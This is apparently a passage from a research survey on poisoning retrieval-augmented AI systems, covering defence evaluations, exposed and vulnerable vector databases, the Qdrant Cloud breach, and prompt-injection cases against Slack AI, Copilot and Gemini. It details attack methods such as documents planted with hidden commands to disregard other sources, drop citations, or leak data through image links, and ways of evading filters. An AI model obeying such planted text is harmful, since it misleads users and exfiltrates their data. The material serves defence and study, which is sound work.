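One of the detectors Dahal and Xiong tested looked for an unusual gap between the retrieved passages' similarity scores, and the system refused to answer whenever it raised an alarm. They set the threshold so that about 1% of normal questions would trigger it. With one planted text per question on HotpotQA, the detector caught 59 of the 60 replies that contained the attacker's answer. This cut the attack success rate from 60% to 1%, but those 59 questions went unanswered, so an attacker who only wanted to disable the assistant on that subject would have succeeded. With five planted texts per question, the detector caught none of the 96 replies that contained the attacker's answer, probably because five planted texts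 all score about the same, whereas a single one stands out from four honest ones.

A defence can also cause new failures. Dahal and Xiong therefore saved four replies to each question, one for each combination of poison or no poison and defence or no defence. They defined the net benefit as $P - J$, where $P$ is the share of questions on which the defence removes the attacker's answer and $J$ is the share on which it introduces that answer. They adapted TrustRAG, which filters suspicious passages and then has the model resolve conflicts between the remaining text and its own knowledge. On HotpotQA with one planted text, the adapted defence removed the attacker's answer from 20 replies and introduced it into 20 others, so the attack success rate stayed at 60%.

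That tie came from simple text matching, which counts any mention of the attacker's answer as a successful attack. Dahal and Xiong read all 40 changed replies and confirmed 16 of the 20 removals but only 6 of the 20 new failures. In the other 14, the model mentioned the false answer while questioning or rejecting it. When a language model judged whether each reply endorsed the false answer, the count fell from 35 without the defence to 11 with it, making it the best of the three defences tested by that measure.

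It is unclear whether TrustRAG also kept correct answers. On 200 ordinary HotpotQA questions with no poison, the judge confirmed 87 answers as correct without the defence and only 29 with it. But it left 147 answers undecided with the defence, compared with 80 without it. Dahal and Xiong draw no conclusion about usefulness from these results. The lack of a clear figure is a serious gap for anyone choosing a defence, since most systems receive far more ordinary questions than poisoned ones.

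Other papers measure usefulness in ways that can hide this problem. *Cordon-MAS* reports the share of ordinary questions that the system answers, whether or not the answers are right. *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (2026) does better by reporting accuracy alongside the ASR and scoring both by text matching and by a judge. Its method, which changes how the answering model attends to its input, achieved higher accuracy and a lower ASR than ordinary attention.

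### What "protected" refers to

The word "protection" covers more than these four outcomes. In *Protection Is Not One Event*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) sorted 118 papers on protecting RAG systems by what each paper's main experiment measured.

| What the main experiment measured | Papers |
|---|---|
| Whether the system resists manipulation and credits the right sources | 47 |
| Whether restricted documents stay out of searches and answers | 26 |
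| Whether an owner can prove that a system used certain documents | 18 |
| Whether answers copy protected wording or reveal personal details | 14 |
| Whether an attacker can rebuild documents from embeddings or indexes | 7 |
| A mathematical privacy bound or a statistical stand-in for one | 6 |

Of the 118 papers, 71 are mainly about something other than poisoning or attribution, and a technique's name does not show which problem a paper addresses. Rewriting retrieved passages before the model reads them, for example, is a defence against copying in one paper and against poisoning in another. "Attack success rate" can likewise refer to false answers, obeyed commands or leaked personal data. A vendor's protection rate is therefore of very little use to a buyer unless the vendor says what the test counted.

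Of the 118 papers, 108 report that their method improved protection. Liu and colleagues do not take this to mean that the problem is nearly solved, because researchers almost always test their defences against attacks they set up themselves. Only 48 papers earned a good rating for testing against attackers who adapt to the defence. The share with a good rating was somewhat higher among papers on manipulation, at 51%.

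### Removing suspicious passages

Filters try to delete poisoned passages between the search and the answer. GuardRAG, one of the stronger recent examples, relies on the fact that several texts written to support the same lie tend to resemble each other. It retrieves ten passages instead of five, drops near-duplicates and sorts the rest into groups of similar passages. It then scores each group of three or more by

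$$\text{suspicion} = \cos(q,\mu)\;\log(n+1)\;\frac{1}{\sigma+\epsilon}$$

where $q$ is the query's embedding, $\mu$ the centre of the group, $n$ the number of passages in it, $\sigma$ their average distance from the centre and $\epsilon$ a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose two groups have the same similarity to the query, 0.8. Five passages at an average distance of 0.3 score about 4.8, and three passages at 0.5 score about 2.2. GuardRAG deletes the group with the highest score, in this case the group of five.

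Jiao and colleagues compared it with three earlier defences on HotpotQA, with five of the ten passages poisoned. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) first and the share of correct answers second.

| Defence | GPT-4o | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% / 73% | 77% / 30% |
| RobustRAG | 33% / 67% | 62% / 38% |
| InstructRAG | 87% / 14% | 80% / 12% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 46% / 54% | 48% / 54% |
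| GuardRAG | 8% / 84% | 6% / 88% |

With GPT-4o, all three earlier defences did worse than no defence. Jiao and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution. However, the result for InstructRAG, which has the model reason about which passages to trust, is consistent with what Dahal and Xiong found. They added a simple instruction to be careful with unreliable evidence, but it gave the model no way to identify that evidence, and endorsement of the false answer rose from 35% to 61% on HotpotQA.

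GuardRAG's formula gives five honest passages that agree closely the same score as five poisoned ones. When Jiao and colleagues tested it with no attack, on collections where honest passages paraphrased each other, it deleted 36% of the honest passages, and accuracy was 72% instead of the usual 90%. A company whose documents confirm each other could therefore lose protection by installing this filter. GuardRAG also ignores groups of fewer than three, so it cannot remove a lone CorruptRAG document. If three honest passages agree and one planted passage contradicts them, the filter may remove the honest ones.

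An attacker who knows about the filter can write texts that resemble each other less. Jiao and colleagues generated 15 candidate texts per question and used feedback from GuardRAG to choose the five that were hardest to group. This raised the ASR under GuardRAG to 23%, still far below the 77% without it. *CleanBase* (2026) applies a similar idea to the whole database, before anyone asks a question. It missed 20% of the planted texts when the attacker adapted without inside knowledge, and 96% when the attacker knew the defence and the system in full. In most cases, though, the altered texts were less successful than the originals even with no defence in place.

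### Reading passages separately and combining the answers

RobustRAG has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers. A poisoned passage can corrupt the answer drawn from it but can't influence how the model reads the others. This allows a provable limit on how many poisoned passages the system can tolerate, a guarantee that no filter based on suspicious wording offers.

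The method depends on honest passages that each contain the answer. Dahal and Xiong adapted a version that combines keywords from the separate answers. With one planted text, it reduced replies containing the attacker's answer from 64 to 42 on Natural Questions, but left them at 60 on HotpotQA. This may be because a model that sees one passage at a time often can't combine the facts that a HotpotQA question needs. Korn's debate system also read passages separately, and it may have had difficulty reaching a conclusion for a similar reason.

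Asking several models does not replace separating the passages. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-layer defence that checks each document as it enters the database, reranks by trustworthiness, and takes a vote among Claude, a Mistral model and a Llama model. Against standard PoisonedRAG texts on Natural Questions, it cut the attack success rate from 79% to 1%.

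Almost all of that came from one rule in the entry check, which blocked documents that contained the user's question word for word. Mohanty and colleagues then left the question out and gave each document an ordinary title, and all 500 documents passed. With these texts, the ASR was 56% without the defence and 62% with it. The defence still reduced the attacker's overall ASR from 79% to 62%, because the attacker had to give up the copied question, which had made the texts more effective. On HotpotQA, the same change reduced the ASR only from 89% to 85%.

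The vote failed because all three models read the same passages. The attack succeeded on 13% of questions when one of the five passages was poisoned, 42% when two were, and 99% when all five were. The models also agreed with each other most when all five were poisoned. On several questions, Claude gave the correct answer and the other two outvoted it. Even without an attack, the system threw out a legitimate passage on 11 of 100 questions, because the models sometimes worded the same fact differently and the system counted this as disagreement.

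*Cordon-MAS* never shows the original text to the model that writes the answer. One model extracts claims from the documents, another checks the claims against each other, and the final model receives only those that pass. This blocks persuasive wording and hidden commands, but requires three or four model calls per question. It does not block documents that support each other's false claims. Liu and colleagues cite a test in which such documents got past 70.3% of the audits in a system with several models.

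### Checking passages against what the model knows

TrustRAG and Astute RAG compare retrieved text with the answer that the model would give without retrieval. Experiments on Natural Questions and HotpotQA probably overstate how well this works, because both datasets draw on Wikipedia, and the models have seen much of it in training. A model that hasn't been trained on a firm's internal price list has nothing to compare with a forged one. Organisations mostly install RAG for questions that their model can't answer by itself, and the check offers little protection on those questions.

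Dates are another possible check, since many false claims are presented as updates. Ahmed and colleagues found that models made little use of them. Large models rarely switched answers when they were given the same old document and told that the current date was before or after the rule changed. When the prompt stated when the document's advice had stopped applying, however, Qwen2.5 72B switched correctly in all 50 cases and Llama 3.1 70B in at least 47.

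They also tried a reranker that favours recent documents. With accurate dates, it reduced the share of correct answers lost to outdated documents by 5 to 10 percentage points. With wrong dates, it never chose the up-to-date document. Anyone who can plant a document can usually give it a recent date, so the reranker may help an attacker unless the dates come from a source the attacker can't edit.

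### Tracing a false answer to its source

Attribution methods look for the passages that produced an answer, so that someone can remove them from the database. RAGForensics starts after a user reports a wrong answer, and uses a language model to identify which stored texts support that answer. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE, which runs before the system replies and needs no user report.

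TRACE measures how strongly each token in a passage pushes the model towards beginning an answer. For a token with embedding $x_i$ and a fixed opening $y$, such as "Yes, the answer is:", the influence is

$$\text{influence}(x_i) = \big\lVert \nabla_{x_i} \log P(y \mid x_{1:n}) \big\rVert_2$$

This measures how much the log-probability of $y$ changes when $x_i$ shifts slightly. TRACE picks the most influential words in each passage and looks for phrases that recur in several passages. It then repeats the calculation with each recurring phrase in place of $y$, and raises an alarm if influential words again recur. The words it finds usually include the attacker's answer, so the operator knows what to search for. Computing the influence requires access to the model's internals, so the method suits models that operators run themselves. Chen and colleagues tested it only on small open models.

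At a balanced setting, TRACE detected about 88% of attacks with five planted texts per question and raised a false alarm on 13% of ordinary questions. A stricter setting reduced false alarms to 8%. If, for illustration, one question in a thousand were poisoned, the balanced setting would produce about 131 false alarms for each real attack in the traffic. That is tolerable if an alarm triggers a second automatic check, but not if a person has to read each one. When at least three honest passages supported the correct answer, the false-alarm rate was 39%, though this comes from only 17 questions. Like GuardRAG, TRACE can mistake agreement among honest passages for a coordinated attack, and it can't detect a single planted document because it needs a phrase to recur across passages.

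Removing all the planted texts repairs most of the damage. On Natural Questions with five planted texts, Dahal and Xiong found 90 questions where the poison had produced a new false answer, and 87 of those answers disappeared when they removed all the planted texts. Partial removal is much less reliable. In 91 of the 92 replies that contained the attacker's answer, at least one planted text could produce it alone, so an operator who finds four of the five may still have a poisoned system.

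## Scans, software flaws and breaches: how often vector databases are open to attackers

In the experiments so far, the researchers put the poisoned documents into the database themselves, so the results don't show how often an outsider could do the same to somebody else's database. Internet scans, records of software flaws and reports of break-ins provide part of the answer, mainly for attackers who write to the database directly. They provide little evidence about attackers who submit a poisoned support ticket and wait for the system to index it.

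None of the evidence below documents an attacker poisoning a vector database. Nearly all of it concerns opportunities for poisoning, such as databases that strangers can write to, and some of it concerns the theft of data or passwords.

### What UpGuard counted

The security company UpGuard (2025) searched the internet in April 2025 for servers running Chroma, an open-source vector database, and found 1,170. Without giving a password, it asked each server for a list of its collections (named sets of entries) and then for their contents. About a third returned data.

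| Group | Servers | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable from the internet | 1,170 | The server replies to strangers, if only to refuse them |
| Returned data without a password | 406 | Anyone can read it |
| Had more than one collection | about 240 | Somebody did more than install it |
| Had five or more collections | about 130 | Probably some sustained use |

UpGuard gives the last two figures as 60% and 32%. The counts in the table are based on the assumption that these are shares of the 406, since collections can't be counted on a server that doesn't list them. The server with the most collections had 4,315. It might belong to a large service, but an automated test that creates a new collection on every run and never deletes any could produce the same count.

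According to UpGuard, most of the 406 servers held rudimentary experiments with little data of their own, but a few looked real. Several described apartments and hotels in and around India, including amenities that visitors to a booking site might ask a chatbot about. One contained customer-support chats and seemed to belong to a firm that helps online shops rank in search engines. Another leaked personal information about people in the Creators programme of the design company Canva.

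UpGuard considered the hotel data harmless to leak because it was meant for the public anyway. But an attacker who poisoned the database could make the hotel's chatbot give guests a false phone number or payment link, and those guests could lose money. A company that protects its most confidential databases first would protect this one last.

UpGuard worried that a customer's private details from the support chats could turn up in an answer to someone else. If the firm keeps adding new chats, its customers can also get text into the database by talking to support. A password on the database would stop strangers from writing to it directly, but customers could still add text this way.

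### Why scans count both too many and too few

Scans find only databases that are reachable from the public internet. Careful operators keep theirs on a private network, since usually only the chatbot's own server needs to contact the database. UpGuard's count also covers only Chroma, not other products such as Milvus, Weaviate and Qdrant, and it dates from April 2025, when the number of exposed Chroma servers was growing.

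The count of 406 servers also includes many that don't matter. Some were probably tests that nobody switched off, and one company may own several. Others may have been honeypots, which are decoys that security researchers set up to watch how intruders behave. A good honeypot looks just like a real unsecured database, and UpGuard doesn't estimate how many it found.

There is also no usable denominator for calculating the share of organisations with an open database. Dividing 406 by 1,170 gives only the share of exposed Chroma servers that returned data. *ChromaToast Served Pre-Auth* (Tonglet, 2026), a report from the security company HiddenLayer, mentions 13 million downloads of Chroma's Python package a month, but that figure can't be used as a count of users because automated builds often download the same package again each time they run.

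UpGuard summarises its result as one-third of servers allowing anonymous access, but that share is a minimum. The other 764 servers either refused the request or had no data, and UpGuard does not separate the two groups. An empty database may be just as open as a full one. It has no users to mislead today, but it could be filled later with the same settings.

### Readable, writable and in use

UpGuard's scan only read data. Testing write access would have meant altering other people's databases, which might have broken a working service and would be illegal in many countries. For Chroma, it is fairly safe to infer that a database open to reading is also open to writing. A server that doesn't authenticate callers can't give them different rights, and UpGuard notes that anonymous users of an unprotected database can update it as well as read it. One exception is a database behind another program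 that passes on searches and blocks everything else.

It is harder to tell from outside whether anyone uses the database. The entries don't usually name the chatbot that reads them, so UpGuard had to guess from the subject matter. An open database meets the first two of the six conditions for harm, because the attacker can write to it without going through the ingestion path. The third still requires a real user to ask a relevant question, which a scan cannot observe.

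UpGuard also demonstrated what could happen next by uploading misleading documents, removing correct ones and replacing others with text that sent users to attacker-controlled resources. This is laboratory evidence, not a case of poisoning found by the scan.

The removals deserve more attention than the uploads. Legitimate passages that repeat the correct answer were the best protection in the basic pipelines, but someone with full write access can delete those passages first. An attacker can also change the text of an existing record and keep its embedding, so that the number of entries stays the same and the record keeps its place in the search results.

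### Passwords that are off, and passwords that everyone knows

Chroma does not require a password unless the operator turns that feature on. Its documentation, as quoted by UpGuard, says this and recommends turning it on for any public-facing deployment. The default is convenient on a developer's laptop, where nobody else can connect, but dangerous when the developer copies the set-up to a rented server and leaves the port open. An exposed database therefore usually reflects two oversights, the missing password and the open port.

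Elasticsearch, a widely used search engine, also once left authentication out by default, on the principle that the web application in front of the database should control access. Its makers reversed this after frequent leaks, according to UpGuard. The defaults of other vector databases, and of hosted versions run by a vendor, may differ from Chroma's. An operator can check whether a particular installation is open by trying to list its collections from outside the company network without credentials.

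Authentication may not keep attackers out if the server still accepts an example key. The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin* (2026) reports a scan by the security company Wiz of 3,074 installations of LiteLLM, software that passes requests on to AI providers. Of these, 294 (9.6%) accepted an administrator key meant only as an example. LiteLLM isn't a vector database, so the rate can't be assumed to hold for vector databases, but people who set them up can make the same mistake. UpGuard tried no keys, so it would count a database with such a key as protected.

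### CVE-2026-45829: a flaw that bypasses the password

Some attackers don't need a password even when a database has one. In May 2026, Tonglet published a flaw in Chroma called ChromaToast (CVE-2026-45829).

The flaw is that the affected server checks a sender's permission only after loading the embedding model named in the request. When a user asks to create a collection, the request can name a model for the server to download from the public platform Hugging Face. Some models include their own code, which the server runs if the request allows it. An attacker without permission can therefore name a model that contains malicious code, and the server will run the code before rejecting the request.

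By then the attacker controls the server process and can reach its stored data, its files and any keys it holds for other services. In the ranking of routes by privilege, this moves an outsider directly from the top row to the bottom one. A password does not prevent the attack, so servers that denied UpGuard access could still be vulnerable. The risk depends on whether a stranger can reach the server over the network and which version of the server software it runs.

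Tonglet looked for exposed Chroma servers with Shodan, a search engine for devices connected to the internet, and found that 73% were running version 1.0.0 or later, the range in which the flaw exists. SecurityWeek's *Unpatched ChromaDB Vulnerability Can Lead to Server Takeover* turned this into the statement that roughly 73% of internet-accessible deployments are affected. That overstates the finding. Chroma has two server programs, one written in Python and one in Rust, and only the Python one has the flaw. If $r$ is the share of the newer servers that run the Rust program, then

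$$\text{share affected} = 0.73\,(1-r)$$

If half of the 73% run the Rust server, 37% of exposed servers would be vulnerable. If nine in ten do, only 7% would be. Nobody has published the share on Rust ($r$), but it could well be high. Chroma's standard start command uses the Rust server. Its ready-made images on Docker Hub, which many operators use instead of installing the software manually, have also used it since version 1.0.0, the version that introduced the flaw. Only servers whose operators chose or kept the Python server are therefore vulnerable, so 73% is an upper limit.

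Chroma was slow to react, if it reacted at all. Tonglet lists four attempts to contact the company between 17 February and 16 April 2026, and SecurityWeek reports that an independent researcher, Azraelxuemo, had reported the flaw in November 2025 and also received no reply. Version 1.5.8 still contained the flaw when HiddenLayer went public. GitLab's *CVE-2026-45829* (2026), an advisory last revised on 29 May, lists versions 1.0.0 and later as affected, with no upper limit. Operators can't assume that a routine update fixes the flaw unless the release notes mention it. Switching to the Rust server does fix it, and Tonglet recommends that those who can't switch allow only trusted machines to connect.

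There is no public sign that attackers have used the flaw. HOL's *CVE-2026-45829*, a listing compiled from vulnerability feeds, does not mark it as known to be exploited. This is weak evidence, because a successful attack is recorded on the server as a failed request, and few people investigate those. The flaw allows both theft and poisoning, but theft seems much more likely. Keys to a company's cloud account are worth more to most criminals than a false answer from its chatbot, so an intruder would probably take the keys and leave the documents alone.

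### One tenant writing to another's data

Some less dramatic flaws in Chroma are more useful to a poisoner. Several customers or departments often share one database server, each as a separate "tenant" with its own collections. OSV's *CVE-2026-45830* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, describes a missing check in Chroma's Python project from version 0.4.17 on. The flaw lets any user with a valid login read, change or delete entries in any tenant's collections without having to run code on the server.

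If several teams at a company share a Chroma server, anyone with the login for an intern's test project, or a leaked key to any collection on the server, could then rewrite the documents behind the customer-service assistant. The database would process the edit as an ordinary change by a valid user.

Chroma still runs an older version of its programming interface alongside the current one. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-45832* explains that requests to the older interface reach the permission check without the tenant's name, so a logged-in user can also bypass the separation between tenants this way. OSV's *CVE-2026-45832* lists versions 0.5.0 to 1.5.9 as affected. Another flaw lets an attacker run code, and Snyk's *Arbitrary Code Injection Affecting chromadb package* (2026) listed no fixed version for it in June. Snyk knew of a proof of concept for this flaw and put the probability of exploitation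 in the following 30 days at 0.29%, using a public forecasting scale.

Counting installations of an affected version would again give too high a figure. Red Hat ships a vulnerable version of Chroma in its own AI products, but those products don't run the affected server by default. One uses Chroma only as a library inside another program, and another uses different vector databases. A security scanner that searches for version numbers would flag both.

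Qdrant has had a similar flaw. *CVE-2026-25628*, an entry in the US government's NIST vulnerability database, describes how a user with read-only rights could make the server append text to files of the user's choosing. Version 1.16.0 fixed it. Appending to a file isn't the same as editing a collection, but the flaw shows that an operator who hands out read-only keys freely is relying on the software to enforce the restriction.

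These are all opportunities for attackers, described by vendors and the people who found them. No one has linked any of them to an actual case of theft or poisoning.

### The Qdrant Cloud breach

On 6 December 2026, the Russian news site SecurityLab reported that intruders had gained administrative access to Qdrant Cloud, the hosted version of the Qdrant database. The report (Antipov, *Qdrant взломана. Хакеры захватили административный доступ к облаку*, 2026) summarises a notice that the German company behind Qdrant sent its customers.

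According to Antipov, Qdrant noticed suspicious activity on 3 December and found that the intruders had been inside since late November. They had used stolen credentials that belonged to Qdrant's internal automation, which gave them administrator rights in part of the system that manages the service. There they obtained credentials for the systems that run customers' databases. The company did not explain how the first credentials were stolen.

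The intruders were apparently still active on the day of the discovery. Between 15:10 and 15:55 UTC, a change to a database's credentials disrupted the web console, the programming interface for managing the service and some software downloads. Qdrant restored them by resetting the credentials. This is the only alteration the report describes. It affected Qdrant's own systems and is not evidence that anyone tampered with customers' documents.

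Here is what Antipov's report supports on each point:

| Question | Status on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Did intruders steal credentials? | Yes, including some for the systems that run customers' databases |
| Did they copy customers' names and email addresses? | Unknown. They had credentials that could read the user directory, and Qdrant did not log such reads |
| Did they copy data from customers' databases? | Not established |
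| Did they change data in customers' databases? | No report that they did; Qdrant told customers to look for unexpected changes |
| How many customers were affected? | Unknown |

The breach was therefore a confirmed theft of credentials that created a serious opportunity for poisoning, but no poisoning is known to have occurred. Under this report's grades of evidence, it doesn't count even as an outside attempt, because nothing indicates that the intruders wanted to change the answers anyone received.

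Qdrant's public posts are consistent with this account but don't confirm it. Qdrant's *Security maintenance* (2026) announced "urgent security maintenance" in one region of Microsoft's Azure cloud on 6 December, with each database there going offline for about 30 minutes while the company replaced the underlying machines. It did not mention an intrusion. The site outages.live copies such posts from many providers, and its *Qdrant Cloud outage, Dec 6 2026 (ongoing)* (2026) shows the same work in five Azure regions that day. The site's *Qdrant Cloud* (2026) records that Qdrant had also worked on those five regions and a sixth on the evening of 3 December, a few hours after the disruption.

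Qdrant Cloud also runs on Amazon's and Google's clouds, and it is unclear from the posts whether the intruders got furthest on Azure or Qdrant simply started there. Qdrant told customers that they didn't need to do anything during the maintenance, so the new machines presumably took over the existing data. Replacing a machine can remove an intruder's software, but any altered documents would remain in the database. Qdrant also advised customers to change their access keys, which keeps the intruder from returning but doesn't undo changes to the entries.

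An attacker may also steal the credentials from somewhere else. Airbyte, whose software copies data between systems, had some of its customers' stored credentials stolen on 16 and 17 November 2026. Tricot (2026), in *What happened in our November cybersecurity incident*, blames two weaknesses in internet-facing parts of the service and believes the attack was part of a wave made possible by autonomous AI agents. A company that uses such a service to fill its vector database must give the service a key that can write to the database. Nothing links the Airbyte theft to Qdrant's, and Tricot describes no poisoning. But neither break-in depended on how customers had configured their databases, so a customer with a perfectly configured database could have been exposed in either one.

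Airbyte has since replaced long-lived credentials with short-lived ones that have fewer permissions. Limiting permissions probably helps more against poisoning than shortening the credentials' lifetime, because an intruder needs only a few seconds to write five entries but can't write any with a key that lacks write access.

### How a customer could tell whether entries had changed

Qdrant advised its customers to check their logs and look for unexpected changes. Request logs may not be enough, because intruders with credentials for the underlying systems might have been able to change the stored data without sending a request to the database. Qdrant also could not rule out that someone had copied the user directory, because unlogged reads leave no trace.

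Changes to entries are easier to detect than copying, because the altered entry is still there. Looking at a random sample is the obvious first step, and it works badly. If an attacker altered $m$ entries and the operator inspects a random fraction $f$ of the database, the chance of seeing at least one of them is about

$$P(\text{found}) = 1-(1-f)^m$$

Suppose the database has a million entries and the operator inspects 10,000 of them, so $f = 0.01$. If an attacker planted 10,000 entries, as in the Black-Hole experiments, the inspection would almost certainly find at least one. If the attacker altered only five entries, the chance of finding any would be only 5%. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the five, the operator would need to inspect 45% of the database. These figures assume that the inspector recognises a fluent false statement on sight.

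A complete comparison with the original documents avoids both problems. The operator splits the originals into chunks again with the same settings and runs a program to compare them with the stored text, which is quick even for a million entries. The program has to check that every stored chunk appears in the originals, which reveals planted and altered text, and that every original chunk appears in the database, which reveals deletions like the ones in UpGuard's demonstration.

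Matching text doesn't prove that the embeddings are intact. An attacker could leave the text unchanged but alter a legitimate chunk's embedding so that no query finds it, which hides the document as effectively as deleting it. To detect this, the operator has to recompute the embeddings with the same model and compare them with the stored ones, allowing for small rounding differences. This takes a lot of computation, but after a break-in it only has to be done once. At that point it may be simpler to build a new database from the originals and discard the old one.

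Rebuilding works only for material that exists elsewhere. An assistant's saved memories, or notes that users typed straight into the system, may have no other copy. For these, the operator needs a backup from before the intrusion. In Qdrant's case, that means a backup from before late November, since one from the first days of December could already contain the changes.

Operators can make later checks much easier by having the ingestion software attach a digital signature to each entry. The signature is a short code computed from the text, the embedding and the metadata with a secret key, which has to stay outside the database. If the application checks the signature on every chunk it retrieves, it can reject anything that someone changed in the database. A plain hash like the one in Open WebUI's records doesn't offer this protection, because an attacker who can rewrite the text can also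 store a new hash to match. Signatures don't reveal deletions unless the operator also keeps a list of what should be there. They also don't stop a poisoned document that arrives by the normal route, because the ingestion software will sign it too.

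## Field reports from deployed products

Signatures can't stop text that arrives by the normal route, and researchers have used that route to attack assistants that companies pay for. Slack AI answers questions from a company's chat messages. Microsoft 365 Copilot draws on an employee's email, files and chats, and Google's Gemini Enterprise does much the same with Gmail, Docs and calendars. Researchers have described five attacks on these products in some detail:

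| Case | What the attacker planted | What the user did | Effect | Vendor's response | Was a vector database involved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack AI, 2024 | A message in a public channel | Asked for a saved key, then clicked a link | The attacker received the key | Patch on 20 August 2024 | Unknown |
| ConfusedPilot, 2024 (Copilot) | A file on a shared drive | Asked about sales | Copilot gave only the false version | Contacted the researchers | Copilot has a vector index, but it may not have returned the file |
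| EchoLeak, 2025 (Copilot) | An email from outside | Asked a work question | Data left the company without a click | Fix in May 2025 | Unknown |
| GeminiJack, 2025 (Gemini Enterprise) | A shared document, email or invitation | Searched for a work subject | Data left the company without a click | Fix by November 2025 | Unknown |
| Copirate 365, 2026 (Copilot) | A document with buried instructions | Asked for a summary, then answered a question | Copilot saved a false memory and later leaked secrets | Fixes in December 2025 and March 2026 | No sign of one |

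All five cases are grade 2 evidence, because researchers changed the behaviour of a product in use and nobody has shown that outsiders did the same. The cases show that planted text can reach an answer in a commercial product. Because the researchers generally supplied the documents and asked the questions themselves, the cases give little idea of how often this would happen among a real company's documents.

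### Slack AI: a public message and a private key

The security company PromptArmor found the first flaw and described it in *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*. The attacker has an ordinary account in the victim's Slack workspace and opens a public channel with no other members. Slack AI searches every public channel, including those the user has never joined. The victim has stored an API key (a password one program uses to log in to another) in a private channel the attacker can't see.

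When the victim asked Slack AI for the key, the search returned both the private message and the attacker's. The model followed the instruction in the attacker's message and showed what looked like an error message with a link to log in again. The URL contained the key, so clicking the link sent the key to the attacker.

The answer cited only the victim's own private channel, and the attacker's message did not appear on the first page of search results. In a second test, the victim asked for a summary of a colleague's messages and received a phishing link, but this answer did cite the attacker's channel. Citations are therefore an unreliable way to notice a planted message, even in a product that is supposed to cite everything it used.

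PromptArmor reported the flaw on 14 August 2024. Five days later, Slack called the evidence insufficient and said that searching all public channels was intended behaviour. PromptArmor published its findings on 20 August, and Slack released a patch the same day. In a statement the next day, Slack (2024) stressed that the attacker needed an existing account in the same workspace, and said it had no evidence "at this time" of unauthorised access to customer data.

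This attack is one of the shared-workspace routes because the attacker needs an account. PromptArmor expected that requirement to disappear, because Slack AI had begun to read uploaded files on the day of the report. An employee might upload an outsider's PDF without knowing it contained a command. PromptArmor had finished its tests before that change and did not try this.

The reports don't establish what kind of search returned the message. Willison (2024), in *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection*, calls it a "RAG-style" search. PromptRiskDB's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*, a copy of an entry in MITRE's ATLAS catalogue, mentions a "RAG database" and classifies the case as an exercise. A plain keyword search would also have found a message containing the key's name.

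### ConfusedPilot: when a false document is not enough

An attack on Copilot by an employee most closely resembles the false-answer experiments. *ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) sets the attack in an invented clothing company, where a regional manager writes a report showing that sales have risen. A saleswoman then puts a report on the shared drive in which she falsely claims that sales have fallen and the company is closing its operations in the region. The sales director asks Copilot how sales are going.

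The false report did not succeed by itself, because Copilot presented both versions with a link to each, and the director would presumably have asked which was right. A single planted text succeeded about half the time in Zou and colleagues' basic pipeline, but Copilot behaved more like Korn's agent, which often listed conflicting answers.

The attacker kept the genuine report out of the answer only by adding a sentence that told Copilot to disregard other documents. A second added sentence removed the citation. A third, which marked the material as confidential, made Copilot refuse to discuss the subject, even though the genuine report was still available. All three additions are commands, so a filter can look for them. A false report without them would probably mislead people only where no genuine document covers the same subject.

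The paper gives only one worked example and reports delays instead of success rates. The false report puts sales in the northern region at \$1.1 million, down 65%. Copilot's printed reply cites that report for the false 65% fall, but also for the genuine sales figure of \$11.1 million. It is unclear whether Copilot blended the false report with the genuine one or the researchers tidied the transcripts.

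RoyChowdhury and colleagues filled a SharePoint drive (Microsoft's shared file storage) with 100 to 500 genuine documents on a subject and added false ones equal to 1% or 10% of that number. When they tried each kind of added sentence on its own, Copilot's answers changed after 74 to 712 seconds. If the command to disregard other documents was already in effect, the other two kinds worked sooner, in one case after 38 seconds. After the attacker deleted the false document, Copilot kept using it for about 42 seconds and showed a dead link as its source. An attacker could hardly rely on such a short period. Because text can enter the index within minutes, a weekly review of new documents would come too late.

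Those delays also cast doubt on whether this was vector-database poisoning. Microsoft's *Semantic index for Copilot*, as of November 2024, describes an embedding index that works alongside keyword search and covers SharePoint files that at least two people can open. The index adds new files of this type once a day, according to the document, but the false reports affected answers within minutes. If the product already worked this way during the experiment, keyword search may well have returned the reports. RoyChowdhury and colleagues say only that, to the best of their knowledge, Copilot searches by embeddings.

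The Cloud Security Alliance reports that Microsoft contacted the researchers after they presented *ConfusedPilot*. The FAQ on the *ConfusedPilot* website mentions no patch. It attributes the problem mainly to weak access control, says other RAG systems have it too, and advises companies to restrict and audit the documents their assistants can read. A patch would be hard to write because the attacker is an employee who is allowed to add files.

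### EchoLeak and GeminiJack: text from outside

The Slack attack and ConfusedPilot both required an account inside the company. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how the security firm Aim Labs avoided this requirement by sending an employee a single email.

The email's instructions were worded as if for the human reader and never mentioned AI, so Microsoft's filter for injected commands let them through. They included a direction not to refer to the email. Later, the employee asked Copilot a work question, and Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material. Its reply included an image whose web address contained sensitive information from that material. When the employee's browser tried to load the image, it sent the information out. Microsoft had restricted images to approved sites, but one approved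 address belonged to a Teams service that would fetch content from anywhere.

The attacker couldn't be sure that Copilot would retrieve the email, because they didn't know what the employee would ask. A short email occupies one point in embedding space, and only questions near that point will retrieve it. Ravia therefore wrote a long email with many sections, each headed with a common office subject such as leave or onboarding, and repeated the instructions in every section. If the system splits such an email into chunks, each chunk lands at a different point. Splitting would therefore have helped this attack, although it hampered some attacks in the chunking experiments.

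Aim Labs had considered a subtler method, which was to spread misspelt copies of a text across the embedding space. Using one of OpenAI's embedding models, the team found that swapping and adding characters could lower the similarity between a text and its copy to 0.7. The team assumed that a language model would still understand the copy. It dropped the idea because it didn't know which embedding model Copilot used. Garra and colleagues' fingerprinting method would not have helped, since an outsider can't query Copilot. The email's many headings were enough to make Copilot retrieve it on various topics, but Ravia doesn't report how often this happened.

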